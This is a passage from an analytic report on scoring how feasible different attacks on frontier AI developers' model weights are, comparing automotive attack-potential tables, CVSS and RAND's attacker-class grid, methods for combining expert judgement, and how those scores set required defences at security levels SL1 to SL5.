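*Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) works through two cases that fit it. A major safety impact with high feasibility gives a risk value of 4, and a moderate impact with medium feasibility gives 2. According to *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023), the manufacturer then decides what to do about each risk mainly from its impact and feasibility ratings. Most analysts would call theft of a frontier model's weights severe whichever method the thief used, so only the top row would apply and feasibility alone would determine the risk value.

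The three rating methods can give opposite results. Suppose somebody plugs a malicious device into a server in a poorly guarded room. Under the attack-potential method, the attack takes less than a day (0 points), it needs a proficient person (3), restricted knowledge of the building (3) and standard equipment (0), and access is easy (1). The total is 7, so feasibility is high. Under CVSS, an attack that requires physical access scores at most 8.22 × 0.2 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.91, so feasibility is very low. The attack-vector method also rates it very low. If the impact is severe, the risk value is 5 under the attack-potential method and 2 under the other two. A developer worried about its own staff should avoid the CVSS and attack-vector methods, which are quicker but treat the need for physical access as a major obstacle.

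### Where raters disagree

Evidence from the car industry suggests that a points table does not reliably make analysts agree. According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), Greiner and colleagues reported that the attack-potential approach gives inconsistent results that often don't reflect reality, and that analysts understand the window of opportunity very differently. Kamtam and colleagues found that the window of opportunity does not separate remote attacks from physical ones, and estimated it by simulation instead of expert judgement. Schröder and Breier, who studied machine-learning models in automated driving, concluded that no single value can express an attacker's effort.

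Analysts also disagree about whether to score a whole attack path or each of its steps. ENISA's rules require one rating for the whole path, even if it has several steps. The system in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) scores each step before working out a cumulative score, on the grounds that rating a whole attack tree directly is often unreliable. Simply adding the steps' points would be a mistake, because if two steps each need an expert, the same person can do both, and the path scores 6 points for expertise, not 12.

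Ratings also differ because raters use different versions of the table. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives 10 points to an attack that takes up to six months, while Common Criteria gives 17 to a six-month attack. The seven-point difference can move an attack from Moderate to Beyond High.

One response is to calculate feasibility instead of asking a rater to judge it. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) does this using the likelihood of attack and required skills listed in CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns. Everyone gets the same answer from the calculation, and it diverged slightly from the standard's own examples in the first scenario. But the result still depends on the judgement of whoever wrote the catalogue entry, who did not have a particular target in mind.

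Under the smart-card certification rules, the developer can challenge the points the laboratory assigns, and the certification body decides if they can't agree. Some of the consistency between certificates therefore comes from this process, and an analyst who borrowed only the scoring table would lose it. Published figures for how often two trained raters reach the same total are hard to find, but a team making a feasibility table could collect its own by having two analysts score the same ten rows separately.

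### Two of RAND's rows in points

The example below applies Common Criteria's table to two rows of RAND's grid, using illustrative assumptions. In the first row, the attacker uses a ready-made tool against an unpatched, internet-facing server. In the second, a security chip inside the developer's data centre holds a key that protects the weights, and the attacker has to extract that key.

| Factor | Attacking unpatched software | Points | Penetrating physical hardware security | Points |
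|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a week | 1 | Up to a month | 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient | 3 | Expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public | 0 | Restricted | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited | 0 | Moderate | 4 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | Basic | 4 | High | 21 |

Neither organisation provides a conversion from totals to attacker classes, so making one requires another assumption. The simplest rule pairs the five bands with the five classes in order. The lowest class able to carry out an attack is then OC1 if the attack needs Basic potential, OC2 for Enhanced-Basic, OC3 for Moderate, OC4 for High and OC5 for Beyond High.

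By this rule, every class can attack unpatched software, and only OC4 and OC5 can penetrate the hardware. RAND's scores for OC1 through OC5 are 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 for the software attack and 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 for the hardware attack. A score above 1 counts as feasible, so the two methods agree on which classes can carry out each attack. This agreement is weak support for either method, since an analyst who knows RAND's scores can choose assumptions that reproduce them.

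The points also don't account for the rest of each row. RAND gives amateurs a 3 for unpatched software because many companies do install their patches. The total of 4 measures only the effort needed when the flaw is present, so it would be the same if just one company in a hundred had left the flaw open. For hardware, the rule puts the attack within reach of OC4, but RAND gives OC4 only a 2, or a 20 to 40 percent chance. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* uses single scores, from 5 for Basic to 1 for Beyond High. The two rows would score 5 and 2, which could be mistaken for RAND scores but don't specify an attacker or a probability.

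Unpatched software stays Basic when any one factor changes by one level. The largest such change, from standard to specialised equipment, raises its total from 4 to 8. The hardware total is much more sensitive. The table below shows the effect of changing one factor at a time by one level.

| Factor and starting level | One step easier | One step harder |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time, up to a month | Two weeks: 19, OC3 | Two months: 24, OC4 |
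| Expertise, expert | Proficient: 18, OC3 | Experts in several fields: 23, OC4 |
| Knowledge, restricted | Public: 18, OC3 | Sensitive: 25, OC5 |
| Window of opportunity, moderate | Easy: 18, OC3 | Difficult: 27, OC5 |
| Equipment, specialised | Standard: 17, OC3 | Bespoke: 24, OC4 |

Seven of the ten changes move the attack to a different class. All five changes that make the attack easier bring it within reach of OC3. One of these five has arguably happened, at least for server memory. ENISA counts equipment that costs up to €10,000 as standard, and between €10,000 and €200,000 as specialised. The price of equipment for tapping server memory fell from about $170,000 to under $1,000, which moves that equipment from specialised to standard.

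### What the points leave out

The method's main advantage is that readers can see the reasons for a score. A reader who doubts the total of 21 can argue that a technician would have easy rather than moderate access, change a 4 to a 1, and recalculate the total, whereas a reader who doubts RAND's score of 2 for OC4 on hardware can't tell which part of the experts' reasoning to dispute. Scores are also easy to revise, because new information about one requirement changes only the points for that requirement.

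The Common Criteria method is hard to apply to an AI developer partly because it was built for a defined product that the laboratory has in hand, with a written description of what the product must protect. Every copy of the product is alike, which is why the window of opportunity counts copies. An attacker can't buy copies of an AI developer's data centre to practise on, and two developers with the same chips may differ in everything around them. Common Criteria also warns that several flaws that each look hard to exploit may together deserve a lower rating, because one can make another easier to exploit. In a company network with thousands of components, attackers usually get in by combining flaws in this way.

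The evaluator's table in Common Criteria gives no points for motivation in any of the three senses the standard describes: how likely an attack is, how much the asset is worth, and how much skill and money the attacker will commit. This is partly because it is difficult to derive a probability from motivation except at the extremes. Developers are still supposed to consider all three when they choose what level of protection to aim for.

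For example, an armed break-in might take less than a day (0) and need proficient people (3), restricted knowledge of the guards' routine (3) and specialised equipment (4), with easy access once inside (1). The total of 11 is Enhanced-Basic, which would put the attack within reach of OC2, but RAND gives it 1-1-1-2-4 for OC1 to OC5. The table has no factor for the risk of prison, which deters most people who could storm a data centre.

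Bribery fits this method even worse. A recruiter who spends more than six months finding and cultivating an employee would score 19 for time, 3 for expertise and 1 for access, and the total of 23 would be rated High. An angry employee who offers to sell a password would score 0, because the attack takes at most a day, needs no special skill and starts with unlimited access. RAND puts both attacks in one row, with scores of 1-1-4-4-5. The points also don't include the bribe money, because it isn't equipment, or the chance that the employee refuses. An analyst could add factors for these, but the scores would then not be comparable with anyone else's.

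### Tools an attacker already owns

RAND's warning about the full cost of an attack applies to any rating that counts the entire effort, because a state that already owns a tool faces only the marginal cost of using it again.

The marginal cost of using the $500,000 Chrome exploit in RAND's example comes mainly from the risk of exposing it. If each use has a 2 percent chance of exposing the exploit, and a replacement costs $500,000, the expected cost is $10,000 per use. That is above zero, but it is a fiftieth of the price that a cost-based estimate would use. If the chance of exposure were 20 percent, the expected cost would be $100,000 per use, and the objection would be much weaker.

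Attack potential has the same problem, because elapsed time includes finding the weakness and developing the attack. The smart-card rules partly solve it. For an attacker who already has the instructions, Thiebeauld's attack scores only the 9 points for repeating it, and after a date set by the certification body, the effort of inventing a technique stops counting for later products. But these rules treat all attackers alike, so they don't account for the point about states, that some attackers have the tool and others don't.

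Defenders of the method can reply that an analyst can score the factors separately for each class. Under Common Criteria, the people who write a product's security requirements can already describe the assumed attacker by factor, for example as an expert with specialised equipment. *Threat Model*, a document from the open-source firmware project OpenPRoT, describes its attackers this way. The next table scores each class by factor for a zero-day in a widely used product that the attacker can reach over the internet. Knowledge and access score 0 in every row.

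| How the attacker gets the exploit | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the flaw and builds the exploit | Up to six months, 17 | Experts in several fields, 8 | Standard, 0 | 25 |
| Buys it for $500,000 | Up to a week, 1 | Proficient, 3 | Bespoke, 7 | 11 |
| Already has it | Up to a week, 1 | Proficient, 3 | Standard, 0 | 4 |

The bought exploit counts as bespoke because it is highly specialised software that costs more than €200,000. An amateur or a lone professional can use only the first route, unless they buy one of the cheapest exploits on the market. A criminal gang with $1 million can take the second, and a state agency with a stock of exploits can take the third. The totals for OC1 to OC5 are then 25, 25, 11, 4 and 4, which follow RAND's ratings of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5 for individual zero-days quite closely. Applying the pairing of bands and classes to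 the single total of 25 would have limited the attack to OC5. That would be wrong even if no exploits were for sale, since OC3 has ten experienced professionals and months to work.

Scoring by class answers the objection, but it would take 950 ratings, one for each of five factors in each of the grid's 190 cells. Ratings in the two right-hand columns would also depend on which tools a state is assumed to own, and public evidence on that is thin and mostly old. Two analysts who agree about everything else could score the same OC4 cell 4 and 25 because one believes the state has a working exploit for that product and the other doesn't.

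## Collecting and combining expert judgement

Disputes about which tools a state already owns call for expert judgement, because a points table can't settle them and public evidence rarely can. RAND asked a group of experts and combined their answers. The same opinions can produce different scores under different rules for combining them.

### How RAND arrived at its 2024 scores

The 32 people RAND interviewed came from six groups.

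| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Senior information security staff at frontier AI companies | 8 |
| Other senior staff at those companies | 6 |
| National security officials specialising in information security | 6 |
| Prominent experts from the information security industry | 6 |
| Independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations | 4 |
| Insider-threat experts | 2 |

Eighteen of the 32 experts worked, or had worked, at a frontier AI developer. They know how such companies store weights, but most presumably know less about how a spy agency plans a burglary. The interviewers asked each expert who else they should talk to. This is a good way to find specialists, though people tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do.

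The first interviews covered threats and defences in general. Scoring came later, in rounds. Experts estimated feasibility on the five-band scale, and RAND drew up tentative scores from their answers. It then showed these scores to experts, asked what they would change, and repeated the exercise. Finally, it held workshops where experts could debate the scores in person.

RAND encouraged experts to start with the scores they thought were wrong, and most commented on only a minority of the attack vectors. If each expert had commented on a third of the vectors, an average vector would have had about 11 commenters, and an obscure one perhaps two or three. The table doesn't show how many experts commented on each cell.

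Some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND could not calculate a true average. It calls each score a conceptual "center of mass" of the opinions it heard. As a result, nobody outside the team can recompute a score. A 2 could mean that everyone said 2, or that most said 1 and a few said 4.

RAND made it a rule to disregard expert opinions that known cases contradicted. It had good reason to, because it found that even some senior security experts don't know about certain offensive tools or assume they can't work.

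In practice, disqualifying scores that conflict with the evidence mostly raises the result. Suppose five experts give an attack 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, which averages 2. If known cases disqualify the two 1s, the rest average 2.7, which rounds to 3. Evidence that would disqualify a 5 is much rarer, because failed operations seldom become public. A few known successes are also weaker evidence against a 1, which means "less than 20 percent", than they would be against "impossible".

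### Where the experts agreed and where they split

RAND reports disagreement by type of attack. Grouping its nine categories gives this picture.

| Categories | Rows | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| The four categories of conventional hacking | 15 | Relatively little variation |
| Nontrivial access, physical access, supply chain, human intelligence | 18 | Very varied |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Most experts agreed that the feasibility was very uncertain |

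The hacking row for direct access to zero-days at scale is an exception. RAND notes that opinions varied most about attacks that academics seldom study or that few attackers use. A state's stock of secret flaws fits both descriptions.

The experts agreed more about some types of attack than others, and more about weaker attackers than stronger ones. The most reliable cells are probably the 42 in the OC1 to OC3 columns of the 14 undisputed hacking rows, where both patterns predict agreement. Both predict disagreement in the 36 cells where the OC4 and OC5 columns cross the 18 rows with varied opinions. Those 36 are about a fifth of the table and include most of the physical and human methods that a state would use against a well-defended developer.

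Experts agree about weak attackers partly because each score covers a range of probabilities. An expert who gives an amateur a 1 percent chance and one who gives 18 percent both write down a 1, and 28 of the 38 scores for OC1 are 1s. But a 5 also covers a range, and experts still disagreed about OC5 even though 20 of its scores are 5s. So they probably do agree more about weak attackers than about strong ones.

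Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that defenders see tens of thousands of OC1 and OC2 attacks every year, and that annual reports track how these attacks change. Fewer OC3 attacks are detected, but there are enough for a decent understanding. Above OC3, he said, there is "huge uncertainty". Some experts told his team that standard industry practice would stop even the most capable states, while others said that no physically possible defence would.

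Nevo thinks known breaches clearly refute the first view. He considers the second a slight overstatement, because states have sometimes wanted information and failed to get it. Averaging the two views would give a middling score that neither side believes, and readers of the table could not tell that the experts were split.

The experts agreed about the risk from insiders, but their opinions on the human-intelligence rows varied. This is consistent because people can agree that a company should worry about its staff and still disagree about how often a bribe would work.

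### The 2026 panel and its yes-or-no votes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used a smaller panel and a more formal procedure. They sent participants worksheets for rating attacks and defences two weeks before a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended in person and ten took part remotely. The team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and coded the notes by theme, including a code for places where a participant's background or interests seemed to drive their view.

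The panel had four security engineers, four security leaders, three specialists in human intelligence, three in hardware, and one each in supply chain attacks, radio attacks, AI research and AI safety. Their backgrounds affected their opinions. Some participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protection was necessary or worth its cost, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered it essential against states. A panel with a different mix would probably have given different answers, even if its members had been equally well informed.

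Participants answered yes or no on whether each attack was feasible and whether it could be mitigated. The team added up the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. But a later chapter describes experts rating attacks from 1 to 5 using the 2024 method. Both descriptions can be accurate only if the later one means the converted scores. The later chapter cites an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix's title is about compartmentalization.

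Converting a count of yes votes into one of RAND's 2024 scores is a problem because the count measures how many experts agree, while each score is a band of probability. In the invented example below, each expert votes yes if they think the chance of success is above 20 percent. The conversion spreads the share of yes votes evenly over the scale from 1 to 5, so that score = 1 + 4 × share.

| What five experts believe | Average probability | Score as a probability band | Yes votes | Score from votes |
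|---|---|---|---|---|
| All say 15 percent | 15 percent | 1 | 0 of 5 | 1 |
| All say 25 percent | 25 percent | 2 | 5 of 5 | 5 |
| All say 90 percent | 90 percent | 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 |

A ten-point change in the probability experts assign moves the voting score from 1 to 5, and a further 65-point change has no effect. The score also depends on what each expert means by "feasible". If one means "conceivable" and another means "more likely than not", they can vote differently even when they agree on the probability.

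The team then compared the panel's ratings of attackers' capability with its ratings of the defences' strength, and called the differences "gap scores". If the comparison is a subtraction, an attack rated 5 against a defence rated 3 has a gap of 2, which suggests the security level is too weak. A negative gap suggests the level requires more protection than necessary. Gap scores are useful for finding what to re-examine. But when both numbers come from votes, a gap of zero may only mean that equal numbers of people said yes to two different questions.

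### Why amateurs score higher on supply chains in 2026

The 2026 panel considered software supply chain attacks feasible even for amateurs (OC1). In the 2024 RAND table, the row for code and infrastructure that a company builds into its own software scores 1-2-4-5-5 for OC1 to OC5, and a score of 1 means at most a 20 percent chance of success. The two tables differ in date, method and the attacker's goal, any of which could explain the difference in ratings.

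The most convincing explanation is a difference in what the thief wants to steal. Malicious code in an open-source package may end up on a researcher's laptop. In 2024 that counted as success only if it helped the attacker get closer to the weights, which a well-run company keeps on servers. Algorithmic insights are often already on the laptop, in code, notes and messages, so the same attack by the same amateur could succeed in stealing insights but fail to steal weights.

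The date explains less about the high scores, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute to the low barrier to exploiting open-source software. One of their examples is dependency confusion, in which a company's systems fetch an attacker's package because it has the same name as an internal one. Security researchers have known about this attack since 2021, three years before RAND published its table. The amount of outside code in AI development may have grown since then, but the panel did not give that as its reason.

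The voting method could have raised the supply chain score too, because an expert who thinks an amateur has a 25 percent chance might well vote yes. But it should have raised other scores as much or more. In 2024, ten rows scored 2 or 3 for OC1, all above the supply chain row. The 2026 panel's examples of attacks open to everyone include three that correspond to rows in that group (exposed credentials, misconfiguration and social engineering), and they now include software supply chains as well. Voting would not change the order of the rows unless the experts' opinions had also changed. The supply chain result is therefore a weak reason to raise the OC1 score for weights, though a developer that trains models with many outside packages should check that row first.

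### Five opinions and three ways to combine them

Suppose five experts put the chance that an OC4 operation would succeed with some method at 5, 10, 15, 60 and 80 percent. The mean is 34 percent, which scores 2, and the median is 15 percent, which scores 1.

Another common rule pools the odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 80 percent is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, and 5 percent is about 0.053. The rule multiplies the five odds and takes the fifth root:

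(0.053 × 0.111 × 0.176 × 1.5 × 4)^(1/5) ≈ 0.36

Converting back, 0.36 ÷ 1.36 is about 27 percent, which scores 2.

The choice between these rules can determine whether an attack counts as feasible, since RAND's threshold is a score above 1. The table shows how the score under each rule is affected when one expert gives a different answer or doesn't take part.

| Panel | Mean | Median | Pooled odds |
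|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 15, 60, 80 | 34 percent (2) | 15 percent (1) | 27 percent (2) |
| The highest says 99 instead of 80 | 38 percent (2) | 15 percent (1) | 41 percent (3) |
| The lowest says 0.1 instead of 5 | 33 percent (2) | 15 percent (1) | 14 percent (1) |
| The highest doesn't take part | 23 percent (2) | 13 percent (1) | 17 percent (1) |

Estimates near 0 or 100 percent strongly affect the result when odds are pooled, so the method suits a panel whose members would say 0.1 percent only if they had evidence for it. Most people don't distinguish carefully between 0.1 and 5 percent, so an analyst who pools odds should ask about any extreme answer before using it.

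The median ignores how extreme the outer answers are, which protects the result from one careless expert. In this example, it also ignores the two experts who might have relevant knowledge. The mean is correct if the analyst believes exactly one of the five experts has the right number and considers each equally likely to be the one. Each answer then gets a weight of one fifth, which gives a result of 34 percent.

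The main problem is that the panel is split, and no rule for combining the estimates fixes that. Three experts think the attack would probably fail and two think it would probably work. The mean of 34 percent is nearly 20 points from the closest expert's estimate. The panelists may have pictured different companies, or the two who expect success may have seen a case that the other three haven't. An analyst should find out why they disagree before calculating anything, and publish the range next to the score if the split remains.

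### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's model

Researchers have developed fixed procedures for collecting and combining expert judgement, known as structured expert elicitation. RAND developed the oldest, Delphi, during the Cold War. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists its core principles as repeated rounds, anonymised feedback and controlled interaction. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons. A coordinator circulates the answers and reasons without names, and the experts answer again. This repeats until the answers stop changing much or the planned rounds are over.

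RAND's 2024 procedure included the rounds and the feedback. But experts in a workshop know who is speaking, so a junior engineer may hesitate to contradict a former intelligence official. The 2026 workshop followed Chatham House rules, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. These rules hide a speaker's identity from outsiders but not from the other participants.

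The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi with two rounds of estimates. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, describes how its researchers use it:

1. Each expert studies the background material, makes a first estimate alone and writes down the reasons.
2. The organisers collect the estimates, summarise them with the median so that outliers have less effect, and lead a discussion of the main disagreements.
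3. Each expert receives a summary of the discussion and makes a second estimate, which may be the same as the first.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates.

The experts don't have to reach consensus in their discussion. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), its purpose is to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking. In the five-person example, the experts could discover at this point that the two camps had different companies in mind.

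Under IDEA, experts also give four numbers instead of one: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the two limits. The organisers can then convert every range to the same confidence level. If an expert says 10 to 40 percent with a best guess of 20 and is 50 percent confident in that range, the usual way to get an 80 percent range is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80 ÷ 50, or 1.6. The lower limit becomes 20 − 1.6 × 10, or 4 percent, and the upper limit 20 + 1.6 × 20, or 52 percent. On RAND's scale, the best guess is on the border between 1 and 2, but the adjusted range runs from 1 to 3.

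Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, gives some experts more weight than others. Every expert answers calibration questions alongside the real ones, and the organisers know the calibration answers or will soon learn them. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the truth should fall below the low value 5 percent of the time and above the high value 5 percent of the time.

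The true answer will fall between a well-calibrated expert's low and high values about nine times in ten. If such an expert answered ten questions, the chance that their ranges would include four or fewer of the true answers is about one in 7,000, so someone whose ranges include only four is almost certainly overconfident. The model turns this kind of comparison into a calibration score. It also gives a higher information score to narrower ranges, because an expert could include every answer by giving ranges too wide to be useful. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration is very poor.

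Weighting the five experts by their answers to calibration questions could resolve the split among them. If the expert who said 60 percent got a weight of 0.5, the one who said 10 got 0.3, the one who said 15 got 0.2 and the others got nothing, the combined estimate would be 30 + 3 + 3, or 36 percent. If the expert who said 10 instead got 0.6, the one who said 15 got 0.3 and the one who said 60 got 0.1, it would be 16.5 percent. Since the method works with ranges for measurable quantities, an analyst would ask each expert for a range in answer to "Out of 100 such operations, how many would succeed?"

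### Evidence that the procedures help

Cooke's model has been tested more than most. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke compared it with equal weighting in 33 earlier studies, using some of the calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to check the results. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 on a measure that combines calibration with narrow ranges. The gain came from the narrower ranges, since equal weighting was better calibrated. Cooke is not a neutral judge of his own method, and the test used calibration questions rather than the questions an analyst wants answered.

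The evidence for IDEA's four-number question is about overconfidence. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), another SaferAI paper, relies on research by Hemming and colleagues, who found that letting experts set their own limits and then state their confidence reduces systematic errors. That is a good reason to use the question, but it doesn't show that the final probabilities for a state operation will be right.

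The same paper shows how much work the procedure takes. One of its models is about an OC3 group using AI for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Experts estimated each of the model's ten risk factors at five levels of AI performance, so each expert made 50 estimates, each with a range and written reasons. With two rounds, this took weeks or months.

RAND's grid has 190 cells. Asking each expert for four numbers per cell would mean 760 numbers per round, which few senior people would agree to. But if each of 32 experts rated the 40 cells they knew most about, every cell could have six or seven experts. The organisers would have to assign the cells, because experts choosing freely would mostly pick software flaws and leave armed break-in unrated.

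Because experts are scarce and expensive, some researchers want to use language models in their place. *Scalable Delphi* cites a study in which simulated ratings correlated moderately with human ones and were too high on average. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop where participants strongly wanted to evaluate this approach and were concerned about how little evidence supports it. They also doubted whether ordinary elicitation works for risks this technical and new, since few people know both the risk and AI development well.

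Simulated experts have an extra disadvantage when filling in a table of weight-theft scores. RAND's 38 rows have been public since 2024, so they were probably in the training data of a model trained since then. Such a model's estimates could agree with RAND's because it memorized them.

### What goes wrong on a panel

RAND saved time by showing experts tentative scores, but people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. Suppose eight experts privately think an attack deserves a 4 and two think it deserves a 2. The average is 3.6, which rounds to 4. If RAND asked the two sceptics first, the tentative score would be 2. If the other eight then each said 3, halfway between that score and their own view, the average would be 2.8, which rounds to 3, so the order of the interviews would have lowered the panel's score by a point.

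Asking for corrections also has the opposite effect, because the people who comment are mainly those who disagree. Two strong objections may move a score while a dozen people who were content with it stay silent. An analyst can avoid both effects by collecting a private estimate from each expert before showing any score, as IDEA does, and by asking for a number even from experts who have nothing to add.

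Shared sources make a panel smaller than it looks. Most security experts have read about the same SolarWinds attack, the same leaked CIA files and the same zero-day prices. If the errors in any two experts' estimates have a correlation of ρ, then n experts are worth only

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones when the analyst averages their answers. Twenty experts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two. With a correlation of 0.3, 32 experts are worth about three. Nobody has measured the correlation for either RAND panel, but it is unlikely to be near zero, and adding more people of the same kind hardly helps. Recruiting from a field the panel lacks, such as physical security or criminal investigation, would help more.

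The discussion stage of every procedure fails when an expert's evidence is classified. An official who knows of a secret operation can give a high number but not the reason for it. The other experts can't tell this apart from an unsupported opinion, and in an anonymous Delphi round they don't even know that the number came from an official. Suppose all 32 of RAND's interviewees had scored one cell, with the six officials saying 90 percent and the other 26 saying 30. The mean would be 41 percent, which scores a 3, and the median would be 30 percent, which scores a 2. With six officials on a panel of 12, the mean would be 60 percent, so the score would depend mainly on who was on the panel.

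For the disputed cells, publishing two scores is better than giving the officials more weight, because officials may also overrate the threat their agencies exist to counter. One score would come from people with access to secret information and the other from everyone else. Readers could then see that the disagreement is about evidence they aren't allowed to examine.

The last problem is the lack of outcomes to score experts against. There is no public case of an OC5 operation against a frontier developer's weights. Calibration questions can partly fill this gap for weaker attackers. An organiser could ask what share of published software flaws attackers are known to have exploited, or how long the average zero-day in the BUSBY data stayed secret, and compare the answers with the actual figures.

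A developer could also use red-team exercises to score the experts on its panel. Before each exercise, it would ask each expert for the probability that the team will succeed. Afterwards, it would give each expert a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If the team fails, an expert who said 80 percent gets a penalty of 0.64, and one who said 10 percent gets 0.01. After a dozen exercises, the developer would know whose estimates to trust about criminals and careless employees. It would know much less about whose estimates to trust about states, because skill at predicting whether a phishing email will work may have little to do with judging an intelligence service that almost nobody has observed.

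## Turning scores into required defences

RAND used its scores to decide which defences each security level requires. It puts a defence against an attack vector in the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 on that vector. For example, if a lone professional (OC2) is the lowest class with more than a 20 percent chance of success using some method, the defence against it belongs in SL2. Higher levels require it too, because each level includes all the measures of the levels below.

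RAND then adjusted the lists in repeated consultations with experts. They considered how defences affect each other, how much redundancy a developer needs in case some fail, and other matters not specific to any one vector. RAND describes this as general engagement with feedback rather than a strict formula, so nobody could reproduce the lists from the 190 scores alone.

### From a row to a measure

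Side channels score 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 for OC1 to OC5. OC4 is the weakest class with a score above 1, so defences start at SL4. RAND's list for SL4 includes protecting the weights' storage location against eavesdropping and the simplest TEMPEST attacks, which spy on equipment through its emissions. SL5 adds noise injection, time delays and a constant response time for the model. The rule explains why protection starts at SL4, but experts had to judge how much stronger it should be at SL5.

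The table below does the same for five other rows. The matches in its last column are approximate, since one measure can help against several vectors.

| Attack vector | Scores | Level under the rule | Closest measures in the lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational leverage | 1-1-1-3-5 | SL4 | SL4: vetting investors and others in positions of influence |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1-1-4-4-5 | SL3 | SL3: insider threat programme. SL4: occasional integrity tests of employees |
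| Extra copies of the data | 2-2-3-5-5 | SL1 | SL2: tracking copies of the weights across the network |
| Malicious portable devices | 2-2-4-4-4 | SL1 | SL3: routine sweeps for unauthorised devices. SL4: a ban on them |
| Access to air-gapped networks | 1-1-2-2-4 | SL3 | SL5: a completely isolated network with few outside connections |

Only the leverage and bribery rows follow the rule closely. The gap for portable devices may be smaller than it looks, because SL1 already requires computers that block malicious code. RAND needed judgement as well as a rule, as the air-gap row shows. Its scores are for victims with an air-gapped network, which SL3 doesn't require, so a company at SL3 may have no such network to defend.

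Some measures are not tied to any one row of the table. SL3 requires two independent security layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. If each layer independently stopped half of all intruders, 25 percent would get through two layers, about 6 percent through four and about 0.4 percent through eight. But if one administrator's account controlled all eight layers, an intruder who stole that account could get past them all.

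The experts also disagreed about measures that protect against many vectors at once. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or infeasible. They were similarly split on limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. They agreed more about which measures to include than about which ones contribute most to security, so the lists are a poor guide to what a developer should build first.

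### Moving the cut-off

RAND could have set the threshold higher. The next table applies three possible thresholds to the 38 rows of RAND's published grid and shows how many rows first require a defence at each level.

| A defence is required if the score is | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 (more than 20 percent) | 10 | 5 | 14 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Above 2 (more than 40 percent) | 3 | 2 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 2 |
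| Above 3 (more than 60 percent) | 0 | 2 | 11 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 moves 28 of the 38 rows. Eighteen enter one level later, eight enter two levels later, and military takeover and built-in backdoors drop out entirely. The total for SL3 stays at 14, but only four of those rows are the same.

The 28 rows that move are exactly those that enter with a score of 2. If the experts had rated that cell one point lower, the row would also have entered later under RAND's own rule. Each score is a rough average of opinions and could easily be off by a point, so the level of most defences depends on a small difference in judgement.

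The other ten rows go straight from 1 to at least 3, or start at 3. Seven involve people or buildings, such as bribes, extortion and evading locks and cameras. Their place in the lists is the same whether the threshold is 1 or 2, although the experts' opinions on these rows varied widely.

There are good reasons for the low threshold. With a threshold of 3, no level would require defences against configuration errors, which probably exist at about half of average companies. Even a score of 1 allows one operation in five to succeed, which is a lot when nobody can recover the weights after a theft. However, the rule ignores how expensive or disruptive a defence is. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that most hurt productivity and collaboration. A threshold that rose with expense and disruption would be easier to justify, but it would require an estimate of both for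 each measure.

### Scores for a weak company, defences for a strong one

The scores are for attacks on an average company with SL1 protection, yet they help to determine what SL4 and SL5 contain. Even amateurs score above 1 in ten rows against such a company, although SL1 is meant to stop them. This is partly because the scores count progress towards the weights as well as complete thefts. RAND also concedes that SL1 is unreliable against all but the most trivial attackers.

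At higher levels, the mismatch could make the lists too long or too short. A company working towards SL4 already has the guards and sweeps for intruders that SL3 requires. These might bring an OC4 operation's chance of an armed break-in (20 to 40 percent at an average company) below 20 percent, in which case that row wouldn't require SL4's extra guarding. But nine rows score 1 for OC3, so the rule requires no defence against them at SL3, and a gang may put more effort into those nine once SL3 has closed the easier routes. If each still had a 10 percent chance and they were independent, a gang that tried them all would make progress with at least one 61 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁹).

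The rule also doesn't determine how strong a defence has to be. If an attack succeeds with probability p, a defence that brings it down to 20 percent must stop a share of

1 − 0.2 ÷ p

of the operations that would otherwise succeed. For p = 30 percent that is a third of them, and for p = 90 percent it is 78 percent. Individual zero-days enter the lists at SL2, where OC2 scores a 2, but at SL5 the defence has to hold against a class that scores a 5.

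An analyst could fix much of this by scoring each attacker class against a company that already meets the security level one below that class (OC3 against SL2, OC4 against SL3 and OC5 against SL4). That would take 114 new judgements (three columns of 38), and any row still above 1 would need a further defence. The gap scores from the 2026 panel on algorithmic insights are a step in this direction, but they have the weaknesses of the yes-or-no votes they are based on.

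### The SL5 Standard

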